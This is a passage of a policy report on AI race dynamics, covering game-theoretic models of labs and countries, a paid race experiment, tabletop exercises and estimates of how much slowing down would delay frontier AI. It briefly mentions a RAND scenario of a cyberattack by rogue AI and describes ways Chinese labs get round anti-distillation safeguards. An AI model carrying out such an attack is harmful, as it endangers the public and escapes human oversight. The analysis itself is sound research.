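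Racing is faster than keeping level with safety by 1 − *g*, so if both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the risk, converted into a constant rate, is lower than this, the firms cannot keep up a permanent joint slowdown. A firm whose rival always races can't slow the rival down, so racing raises its profit growth by (1 − *g*)α. If the risk is higher than this second limit, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can pace themselves. Between the two limits, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

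With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a risk of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced. But a firm that slows down temporarily against a rival that always races gets 1.5% less than it would by racing. This is the situation Hassabis and Amodei described, in which each would slow down if the other did but neither wants to do it alone. It exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other, and if β were 0, the two limits would coincide. Faster safety research lowers both limits and so makes pacing easier. Nobody has measured these rates for the AI industry, so we can't use the model to tell which of the three situations the industry is in.

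Secrecy makes pacing harder here too. When the risk is between the two limits, pacing lasts only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. A long delay lets a firm gain a large lead before its rival can respond. Anthropic and OpenAI create this kind of delay when they keep their best models in-house for months.

These results seem to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information increases the danger. The results differ because teams in their model choose their precautions only once. Learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to take more risk, and nobody can respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms act over time, so a firm that can see its rival slow down can reward it by slowing down too.

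### Separating the prize from the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how many months competition might take off AI development. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose what share of their compute to use for making models more capable. Using a larger share lets them finish sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make their models safe. A catastrophe at any one lab wipes out the value of all three.

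The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and being first improves a lab's chances of winning it but doesn't guarantee a win. With Gan's numbers, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. He calls this the lab's hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks over time. Under a common rule that slows every lab equally, a lab loses only the month itself, so the hurdle is 0.25%, the value he assigns to that month. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the danger its own research creates, so the delay has to remove three times as much, or 0.75%. The lab's worry about losing the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

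The next table shows what happens when Gan removes the two incentives separately and together. The 37-month figure in the second row comes from applying his formula to the research share he reports.

| Conditions | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race for the prize and count a third of the danger they create | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
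| Labs race for the prize but count all the danger they create | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect the prize, and labs count a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one research share for every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest for the prize accounts for more or less of the added risk depending on which of the two incentives Gan removes first. The probability of catastrophe is 69 points higher under racing than under a common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91%. Removing it second eliminates 39%, and the average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the incentives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to everything it gains from speed, including its better chance of the prize.

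Those percentages measure danger. The months are more relevant to the pace of development, and they depend less on the order of the changes. Ending the contest first adds 37 of the 51 months between racing and a common rule (73%), while ending it second adds 32 (63%). Under Gan's assumptions, the contest accounts for most of the speed in either order.

### What the numbers depend on

Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and most of the important ones are assumptions. He takes the 18 months, the 75% probability of catastrophe and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His own assumptions are that compute doubles every six months, the prize makes up half of what is at stake for the labs, the labs discount the future by 3% a year, and the racing labs' research share is 50%.

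That last assumption is particularly important. Gan assumes, rather than finds, that labs spend half their compute on research, and then makes the contest just strong enough to explain that share. Any speed that discounting and the neglected danger cannot explain is therefore attributed to competition. A real lab might hurry because it wants revenue sooner or because its leaders think the danger is small, but in the model that haste would also count as an effect of competition.

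The contest's share of the gap changes when the danger is lower. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first, 20% when he removes it second and 44% on average. Below about 11.8%, no strength of contest can produce the assumed behaviour, because labs would spend more than half their compute on research even if speed did nothing for their chances of winning the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5–10%, though he reasonably points out that the probability should be higher in a full-speed takeoff. Still, if lab leaders believe the survey figures, they would hurry even without a contest for the prize, because they discount the future and other labs bear part of the danger.

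The fit also fails when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Slowing down gives the labs more time to learn about safety, but it also prolongs their exposure to dangerous models. In a short takeoff, each month of exposure carries more risk, so delay reduces the danger less overall. If Gan keeps the strength of the contest fixed instead of refitting it, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff race as hard as the model allows. The fit also fails when a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the danger too little, or when too much of the danger comes from having powerful models rather than from building stronger ones.

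In Gan's model, small changes to the industry greatly alter the length of the takeoff. It lasts about 28 months with two labs, 18 with three and less than 15 with four. Making the contest half as decisive lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 29. The 69-month takeoff under a common rule is an extreme case, because it requires the labs to stop nearly all capability research while their stock of chips keeps growing. Gan chooses that rule to maximise the labs' joint payoff, without counting what customers or the rest of society would gain or lose.

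Gan uses the same model to argue that one lab's restraint would achieve much less than a common rule. He also argues that the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement from September 2026, would not slow the race. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are more hopeful about what a single company can do, because in their model a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. The disagreement again comes from the models' different assumptions about the prize and the competitors' choices.

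### How competition can reduce innovation

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition encourages innovation. A company invents partly to earn high profits before others copy it, so competitors who copy quickly can make inventing less worthwhile. But a company with close rivals can get ahead of them by inventing something better. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and four colleagues combined these arguments and tested them on the patents of British firms. They found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted U.

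Their explanation depends on how close the competitors are. When firms are level, more competition gives each a reason to pull ahead. When one firm is far behind, more competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it tries less hard. Fudenberg and Koh note that older models of research races also include laggards who become discouraged. People may respond differently from firms in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind to greater risk-taking.

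The leading American labs keep overtaking one another, so they resemble the level firms, which have good reason to try to pull ahead. A Chinese lab several months behind has less to gain from a small improvement, although copying makes catching up cheaper. Cheap Chinese imitations could speed up the American leaders by pushing them to develop the next model sooner, or slow them down by convincing investors that frontier models are no longer profitable. The inverted U is a reason not to assume they will speed up, but we can't tell from data on British manufacturers which side of the peak the AI industry is on.

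### From companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in footnotes to both papers that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the same basic reasoning to the two countries and warn that a race between them could become a race to the bottom on safety. They also think China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence first. If they are right, the models better describe a race the two governments could still start than one they are already running at full speed.

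The trade-off between safety and speed applies to countries fairly easily. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but their formula also works with a separate enmity for each rival. Suppose the nearest American competitor is 0.1 behind the leader with enmity of 0.2, and the nearest Chinese competitor is 0.6 behind with enmity of 1. The American competitor limits the leader's safety to 0.5 and the Chinese one limits it to 0.6, so the lower, American limit applies. If the Chinese competitor narrowed its gap to 0.4, its limit would fall to 0.4 and apply instead. Competition within the United States can therefore set the pace today even if hostility between the countries is much greater.

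The prize in these models is harder to apply to countries. Companies compete for customers, while a country might win military power or influence. The size of the prize depends on how long a lead lasts. A report from the research organisation RAND contrasts the view that AGI could give the leader a permanent advantage with the view that rivals would invest and imitate until they caught up, as they have with earlier technologies. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the competition with China is a race.

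The problem of the shared danger should be less severe for governments than for companies. A company can lose no more than it is worth, but a government has reason to care about the harm a catastrophe would do to its whole population. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account. This advantage would not help a government that dismisses the danger, as President Trump has.

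Results about the number of competitors don't transfer directly to US–China competition, because each country contains several labs. A US law that held all American labs to the same rule could remove much of the pressure Gan describes, but the pressure from China would remain. Gan also assumes that labs are identical, while the two countries' leading labs differ 16-fold in compute.

The models also leave out most of what a follower learns from the leader. Gan, who does not include foreign rivals, comes closest by assuming that every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, each one faces the full danger of its own research, and all slow to the pace a common rule would set. Distillation is a delayed, mostly one-way version of this sharing. It reduces what an American lab gains over China by being first, but the lab can still gain a lead over its American competitors.

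Detection and trust matter between countries for the same reasons as between companies, but are probably harder to achieve. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A separate paper by Gan covers verified restraint between countries. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that if two governments would both prefer to slow down, it is worth spending money on ways to see what the other side is building, and that promises alone would probably not be enough.

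## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

Formal models assume that competitors calculate their best move, but people might not behave that way. Researchers have tested this by paying volunteers to play a simplified race and by asking people to act as governments and AI companies in simulations. In the most relevant experiment, volunteers took more risks after their opponent did. There is weaker evidence that falling behind also made them reckless. Players in the simulations often raced, although the rules usually put them in a race from the start. None of these studies measures how much competition speeds up AI development.

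### Paying people to race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han matched volunteers in pairs online. Each volunteer played a company in a technological race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won £2, and tied players shared it. Players also earned between one and five pence a round, with more for Unsafe choices.

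The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The table shows how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round, alongside what two players could expect to earn in a nine-round race, calculated from the rules.

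| Maximum risk | Each player's expected earnings if both always choose Safe | If both always choose Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is no real conflict between speed and safety. At 90%, two reckless players lose almost everything, yet participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Unsafe is tempting because a player whose opponent always chooses Safe can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds, at a 10% risk of losing it.

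The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting any data, which makes it harder to present a striking result afterwards as the one they were looking for. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices in the race. The results supported neither prediction.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, and participants chose Unsafe more often in it. But the researchers ran the three versions at different times, so they did not randomly assign people to a risk level. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, and allowed for partners' influence on each other, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

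### Copying a rival or catching up

After both predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that people tended to follow their opponent. In the most detailed regressions, an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round had a log-odds coefficient of about 0.6, meaning that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 (*e*^0.6) times as high. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent chose Safe would have about a 65% chance after the opponent chose Unsafe.

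The effect is smaller in the preregistered regression, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. The odds are only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The baseline may hide some real influence, because two players who provoke each other from the start get a high baseline. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal, since every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

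The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one regression (p = 0.048). In another, which leaves out each player's first choice of the game, the increase was about a quarter and not significant (p = 0.113). When both players had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that the player in front was more likely than the one behind to choose Unsafe again.

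The rules may also explain part of the effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose had no setback to fear from choosing Unsafe. An AI company that is behind its rivals, by contrast, can still cause an accident.

If people take more risks when they fall behind, holding China back could make its developers less careful. But if people mainly copy each other, one competitor's restraint might spread, as it does in Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's model. The experiment gives somewhat more support to copying, but the evidence is only a correlation among strangers playing for £2.

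The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that matters most in the models. When a winner suffered a setback, the opponent lost nothing. People might take more risks if others bore part of the harm, or fewer if they felt responsible for it, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

Participants saw each other's choices after every round. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, detecting a rival's choices this quickly helps competitors slow down together, but in this experiment it did not lead to mostly safe play. Unlike real governments, though, the participants could not negotiate.

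Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. Their data offer little direct support for this, because every participant had exactly one opponent, with no solo games for comparison. The earlier contest experiments they review offer more support. People often took greater risks when the winner took most of the prize or when they were unlikely to win, though the results varied with the rules and the participants. Han's funding came partly from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development.

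### Intelligence Rising

Tabletop games give players more freedom. Between 2020 and 2024, facilitators ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about how advanced AI might develop. Four teams typically represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The teams try to acquire researchers, computing power and data. They decide how to use these resources and how to deal with each other, and facilitators work out the consequences.

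Drawing on facilitators' experience, the game's developers report that a race usually developed among the companies, which stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and the developers have grown more worried about this over time.

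They also concluded that AI could develop in very different ways, which bears on how much one actor can change. If teams start in similar positions and end up far apart, either their decisions or chance events must have a large effect. Facilitators' memories are a poor way to separate the two effects. Someone would have to replay the same situation many times and change one player's decision.

The other lessons are weak evidence too. Facilitators are likely to remember a session that ended in war better than one that ended in long negotiations. They also influence what happens by judging the results of players' moves. The designers intended the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and built it around conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI, so it is not surprising that players race. The finding about chips has a similar problem, because the effect of a shortage in the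 game depends on how much importance the rules and facilitators give to chips.

Even so, the game has been cited in the policy debate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, considers whether China might attack the United States to avoid losing. Part of its evidence is a judgement by the game's developers that, without a treaty, the state that is behind "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks". That judgement may be correct, but players lose nothing by starting a war in a game, and some may choose war because it is more interesting than further talks. *The Manhattan Trap* also draws on nuclear strategy, and China's published nuclear policy is better evidence about China than the moves of players representing it.

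### A simulated American cabinet

RAND has run exercises that more closely resemble real government. Participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet members and senior officials who consider security problems before they reach the president. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group has to recommend a response to a crisis.

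*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support, claiming it had passed a threshold that amounted to AGI.

The scenario tests how participants would respond to a Chinese advance that they are certain to notice, which is one step the race claim depends on. Many wanted to go faster. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified government data. American politicians have already supported measures like the first two, so the exercise seems fairly realistic in this respect.

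Participants drew different conclusions from the same news, however. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

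These findings suggest that the American response to a Chinese breakthrough would depend partly on what decision-makers already believed about AI. But their views on China could also shape what they say about AI. Someone who already wants to confront China has a motive to argue that being first is decisive, and we can't tell from a discussion which opinion came first.

The scenario is also far more alarming than anything known about Chinese policy. The $200 billion in the scenario is about 16 times the private AI investment that Stanford recorded in China. Because China's programme was scripted, participants could propose an understanding with Beijing but could not find out whether Beijing would accept one. A recommendation to invest does not show that AI would have advanced sooner.

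Exercises in Europe also cast doubt on how quickly governments could respond. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that international negotiations moved too slowly during a simulated crisis, and that governments knew only what the developer chose to tell them. The exercises did not simulate a US–China race, but a government that depends on companies for information may learn about a rival's advance late, or from a company seeking government money.

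### How players differ from governments

Volunteers have far less at stake than a president, which could affect behaviour either way. A president might be more careful with millions of lives than a volunteer is with £2. But a president could also lose an election or a war by letting a rival get ahead, and no online experiment creates anything like that pressure to keep up.

Companies and governments also decide differently from individuals. Each participant in the online experiment chose alone, within two minutes, and the group in Two Moonshots only had to agree on advice. An American decision to speed up AI may require money from Congress, permits from local authorities and the cooperation of companies that have their own plans. Some of these parties will object, and any of them can cause delay.

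The participants also differ from the officials who make these decisions. More than half of those in the online experiment came from South Africa or Poland, and none had to answer to voters or a ruling party. People who volunteer for tabletop games probably take advanced AI more seriously than the average official does, which could make them more afraid of losing a race or more willing to stop one.

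A game's script limits what its players can believe. Intelligence Rising assumes that AI may become powerful enough to transform the world, so players can't easily dismiss that idea the way some of President Trump's advisers have. RAND left more room for doubt, because participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true. But its scenario began with a Chinese government that had already decided to race, and whether China has done so is one of the main points in dispute.

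A better test would give randomly chosen groups of officials the same briefing, except that half the versions would include a Chinese AGI programme and the rest no foreign programme. The difference between the groups' recommendations would show how much the Chinese programme influenced them. RAND's other published scenario can't supply the comparison, because it differs in far more than the Chinese programme. A second report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four runs of that scenario, in which the crisis was a cyberattack by rogue AI. CNAS (2026) has recommended another exercise, on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Officials could learn from it how they might slow China down, but not how much the rivalry speeds up American companies.

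## Calculations of what slowing down would achieve

How much a slowdown would achieve depends on who slows down. On the available figures, an American company that nearly stops while its rivals carry on delays the frontier by about two months. The United States acting alone could delay it by a year or more without losing its lead, mainly because Chinese labs learn so much from American ones. An agreement with China could allow a longer delay, but it would become harder to police as both countries' stocks of chips grew. Most of these numbers come from Gan and depend on assumed inputs, which makes his dates less reliable than his explanations.

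### One company

In Gan's model, three racing labs each spend half their compute on capability research and take 18 months to get through the takeoff, the period in which AI comes to surpass human scientists. A lab that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% takes 22.1 months, only about four months longer.

The delay is small for two reasons. First, research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so half the compute still gives 71% of the speed. If the stock of chips never changed, halving compute would lengthen an 18-month takeoff to 18 × √2, or 25.5 months. Second, compute doubles every six months, so the slower lab does its later work with more chips than the faster lab had at the same stage.

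Because of the square root, research capacity doubles every 12 months. The research a lab has completed by month *T* is therefore proportional to √*x* × (2^(*T*/12) − 1), where *x* is its research share. At full speed, the bracket reaches 1.83 in month 18. To complete the same amount of research with half the share, the bracket has to reach √2 times that value, or 2.59, which happens in month 22.1. Gan assumes both the square root and the doubling time, so this result follows from his assumptions and isn't based on observations of a real lab.

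The next table shows what happens when one lab restrains itself and the other two respond in their own interest. The research shares and probabilities are Gan's, and most of the figures in months come from applying his formula to those shares.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | First lab finishes | All finish, if a common rule sets the same share | Probability of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Probability under the common rule |
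|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | Month 18 | Month 18 | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | Month 18.5 | Month 28 | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | Month 18.7 | Month 33 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | Month 20 | Month 69 | 57% | 6% |

A lab that gives up nearly all its capability research delays the first arrival by two months, about 4% of the 51 months that a common rule would add. It achieves a larger share of the common rule's reduction in danger, 27%, partly because its own models stop contributing to the risk. Restraint by one company may therefore improve safety somewhat even if it hardly changes the pace.

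In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize for commercial leadership. If one lab slows slightly, the other two also slow when the prize is more than half of what the labs have at stake, and speed up when it is less. Gan sets the prize at exactly half. His labs also can't hire a restrained lab's engineers or take over its chips, which real rivals would probably try to do. On the other hand, his labs are identical, and a slowdown by a company far ahead of the others would have more effect. No American company has had such a lead recently, since a record on Epoch's index typically lasts about seven weeks.

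Gan also applies the model to the voluntary White House Accord. The Accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model the labs still spend 50% of their compute on research and finish in 18 months. This result is close to an assumption, because the model fixes the safety share and lets labs choose their research share, and a promise of audits changes neither.

He therefore supposes that the audits make every lab raise its safety spending from 5% of compute to 25%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs respond to the lower danger by putting the remaining 75% of their compute into capability research. By his formula, that shortens the takeoff to about 16 months. No real company would go that far, because it would have no compute left to serve customers, whose payments the model ignores. The size of the speed-up therefore isn't credible, but safety work could plausibly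 make developers more willing to hurry.

### The objection that China would overtake

A government could impose a common rule on all American labs, but the usual objection is that China would then take the lead. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) argued that a country in China's position does not typically agree to slow down. It cited the 39-point gap Stanford reported between the best models, and China's lead in research citations, patents and robotics. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts a version of the objection, saying that a slowdown must not exceed the American lead.

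Some people in Washington want the US to be further ahead before it slows down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking them how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. If the required lead grows whenever the actual lead does, no calculation can show that it is safe to slow down.

People who raise the objection also tend to assume that China would continue at its present speed. If it did, a seven-month lead would allow a seven-month pause. ChinaTalk rejects that assumption and concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI without an agreement and still stay ahead. The newsletter considers two kinds of slowdown.

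In the first, the government restricts what labs can use, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) rule that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months gives a rough estimate of the loss. Halving American compute would reduce the lead from 6.5 months to 3.25, and cutting it by three-quarters would eliminate the lead. The second estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese labs would gain less from drafting as the gap closed. Still, ChinaTalk's conclusion depends on how severe the limit is.

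The same rule suggests that limiting compute would do little to slow the frontier. Even a measure as drastic as halving every lab's compute would delay progress by only about three months by IFP's rule, or four by Gan's. Progress would soon return to its old pace if compute then kept growing at the old rate, so a lasting slowdown requires slower growth in compute. Restricting the use of AI in research could have a larger effect, since METR's researchers attribute most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to that use.

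In ChinaTalk's second scenario, labs keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind released American ones and American labs add a six-month wait. The public gap would at first shrink to about a month, because Chinese labs would still be using data they had already collected. They would then run short of newer models to learn from, and the gap would widen again. ChinaTalk reasons that if learning from American models is worth about six months to Chinese labs, the balance might not change much, and the true American lead might even grow.

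Delayed releases could therefore protect the lead, but as ChinaTalk acknowledges, they wouldn't slow the growth of capability. They also wouldn't stop Chinese labs from obtaining stolen methods or buying the same training data a few months later. American companies would lose sales, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

### What light safety rules would cost

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander considers much less demanding rules. The largest companies would have to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out how their models should behave, protect whistleblowers, and test whether a model can help cause mass casualties. If it can, the company would have to tell the government. The tests would require some staff and compute, but Alexander says the cost would be tiny compared with that of a training run.

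IFP's rule supports him. If the tests used 1% of a lab's compute, its lead would shrink by a day or two, and at 10% it would shrink by only about two weeks. A safety rule could still cause a long delay without using much compute, for instance by making a company wait for official approval before it trained a larger model. Alexander's rules would not cause that kind of delay. He has a good answer to politicians who say that any safety law would give China the lead, but his rules would also barely slow American AI.

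### How long a halted leader would stay ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how quickly a foreign rival would catch up with a leader that stopped. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, his term for the flow of knowledge from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap.

A simplified version shows why catching up can take longer than the original lag. Suppose both countries advance one unit a month and the follower is six units behind. The follower gains 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. When the leader stops, the follower still advances at nearly one unit a month at first, but it gains less from diffusion as the gap narrows. Once the gap has fallen to three units, there is half as much left to learn from the leader, and the follower advances at only 0.6 units a month. It catches up after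 about 12 months instead of six.

Gan took the 12-month figure and a lead of four to eight months from the AI Futures Project, which is also the source of his 18-month takeoff. He then calculated how much diffusion would have to contribute for the 12-month figure and the lead both to be true. With a six-month lead, diffusion would have to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress in his full model, but nobody has measured that share.

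Gan also models followers that rely more on their own research. The table expresses their research capacity as compute, using his assumption that capacity rises with the square root of compute. All start six months behind.

| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1/58 (Gan's main case) | 81% | 12 months |
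| 1/14 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 1/6 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 1/2 | 0% | 6 months |
| Equal | 0% | 4.4 months |

A follower with equal compute and no help from the leader needs less than six months because today's larger stock of chips lets it make the same progress faster than the leader did. The second row is closest to IFP's 16-fold ratio between the top American labs and the Chinese ones. The match is loose because that ratio combines several labs on each side, but the row suggests that a leader that halted would have about nine months rather than 12.

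A leader can sustain a slowdown for much longer than a full stop. It stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's main case, American labs could reduce their research share to 0.85% and take 47 months over the takeoff instead of 18, with the follower drawing level just as they finished. If the follower had a fourteenth of their compute, by his formulas they would need a share of about 3.6% and could take about 35 months. Without a foreign rival, a 69-month takeoff would suit the American labs, but at that pace the follower would overtake them after about 14 months. In this model, China limits how far the United States can slow down alone, but the United States could still delay the takeoff by well over a year.

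A shorter slowdown can be safer than the longest one, because the follower keeps building dangerous models of its own. At a research share of 0.85%, the probability of catastrophe is still 72%, compared with 80% if both countries race. The best constant share by Gan's criterion is 2.5%, which lowers the probability to 57% and gives a takeoff of about 38 months.

### Domestic rules while China keeps going

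The AI Futures Project has proposed stricter domestic regulation than Alexander defends. In the version Gan recounts, outside assessors estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government caps it. The group judges that this would reduce the probability of catastrophe during the takeoff from 75% to about 40%. It was already fairly confident of the American lead. Its *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals American methods and models but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it lacks compute.

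Gan simulates several ways to slow the leader while the follower races. His results depend heavily on what happens when the first country finishes. In one version, that country's AI ends the danger everywhere, for example by stopping the other country's project. In the other, both projects run to completion.

| American policy | Catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe if both projects run to completion |
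|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research only with models from some months earlier | 87% | 97% |

The monthly ceiling is the closest of these to the AI Futures Project's cap. It lowers the danger from 75% to 65% when there is no foreign rival, but increases the danger when there is one. This is because a ceiling takes effect mainly near the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous. The follower can then catch up, leaving two very capable and risky projects instead of one. Fixed research shares work better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

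All these percentages start from the group's 75%, which is a judgement, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. The difference between the ceiling and the fixed shares is more informative than either number. Slowing down early in the takeoff uses up the lead when doing so is least dangerous. If both projects run to completion, however, no American policy in the table brings the danger below 86%, so an American slowdown would leave most of the problem unsolved even if it succeeded at home.

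### Whether drafting still matters

The hopeful results for a country slowing down alone depend on drafting, in which labs that are behind advance by following the leaders. An American slowdown also slows Chinese labs if they advance mainly by following American ones, but they will carry on if they advance mainly through their own research.

Some evidence from late 2026 suggests that distillation, one form of drafting, matters. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. An anonymous source said that American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The American rule on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, so it probably didn't cause the original delay, though the source thought it could postpone the release into 2027. This is one person's account,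 and Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November.

Moonshot appears to depend more on compute. It attributed Kimi K3's gains to a new architecture and denied that they came from distillation, though it had an obvious interest in denying this. But a person familiar with the company said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the interval between major releases from six months to a year.

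Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered a way to reconcile these accounts in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Blocking distillation soon slows updates to existing models because it affects the later stages of training. A shortage of compute affects the initial training of a new flagship model, and its full effect takes longer to appear.

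The size of that effect is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. Under IFP's rule, losing a third would set Chinese labs back only about two months, so the six months in the title must include something else or measure a lead in compute rather than capability. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* predicts that the controls will hurt smaller labs most because they need new models to raise money, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

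Drafting may also continue despite the safeguards. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to below 1%. But ChinaTalk notes that researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that training other models on this reasoning greatly improved them. Chinese resellers also offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' prompts and the answers as training data.

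Less drafting could mean that a halted American leader has more time before Chinese labs catch up, or less, depending on the reason. If safeguards reduce drafting from now on, the leader gains time. Halving the rate of diffusion in Gan's model lengthens the catch-up from 12 months to 14.9. But if Chinese labs never needed much help to stay six months behind, the leader has less time than Gan assumes, perhaps as little as six months. Effective safeguards would also weaken ChinaTalk's case for delaying releases, since a delay does little to hold back Chinese labs if they can't learn much from the new model anyway.

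### An agreement between two countries

If both countries stop together, neither has to give up its position, but each must be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan recounts it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited facilities.

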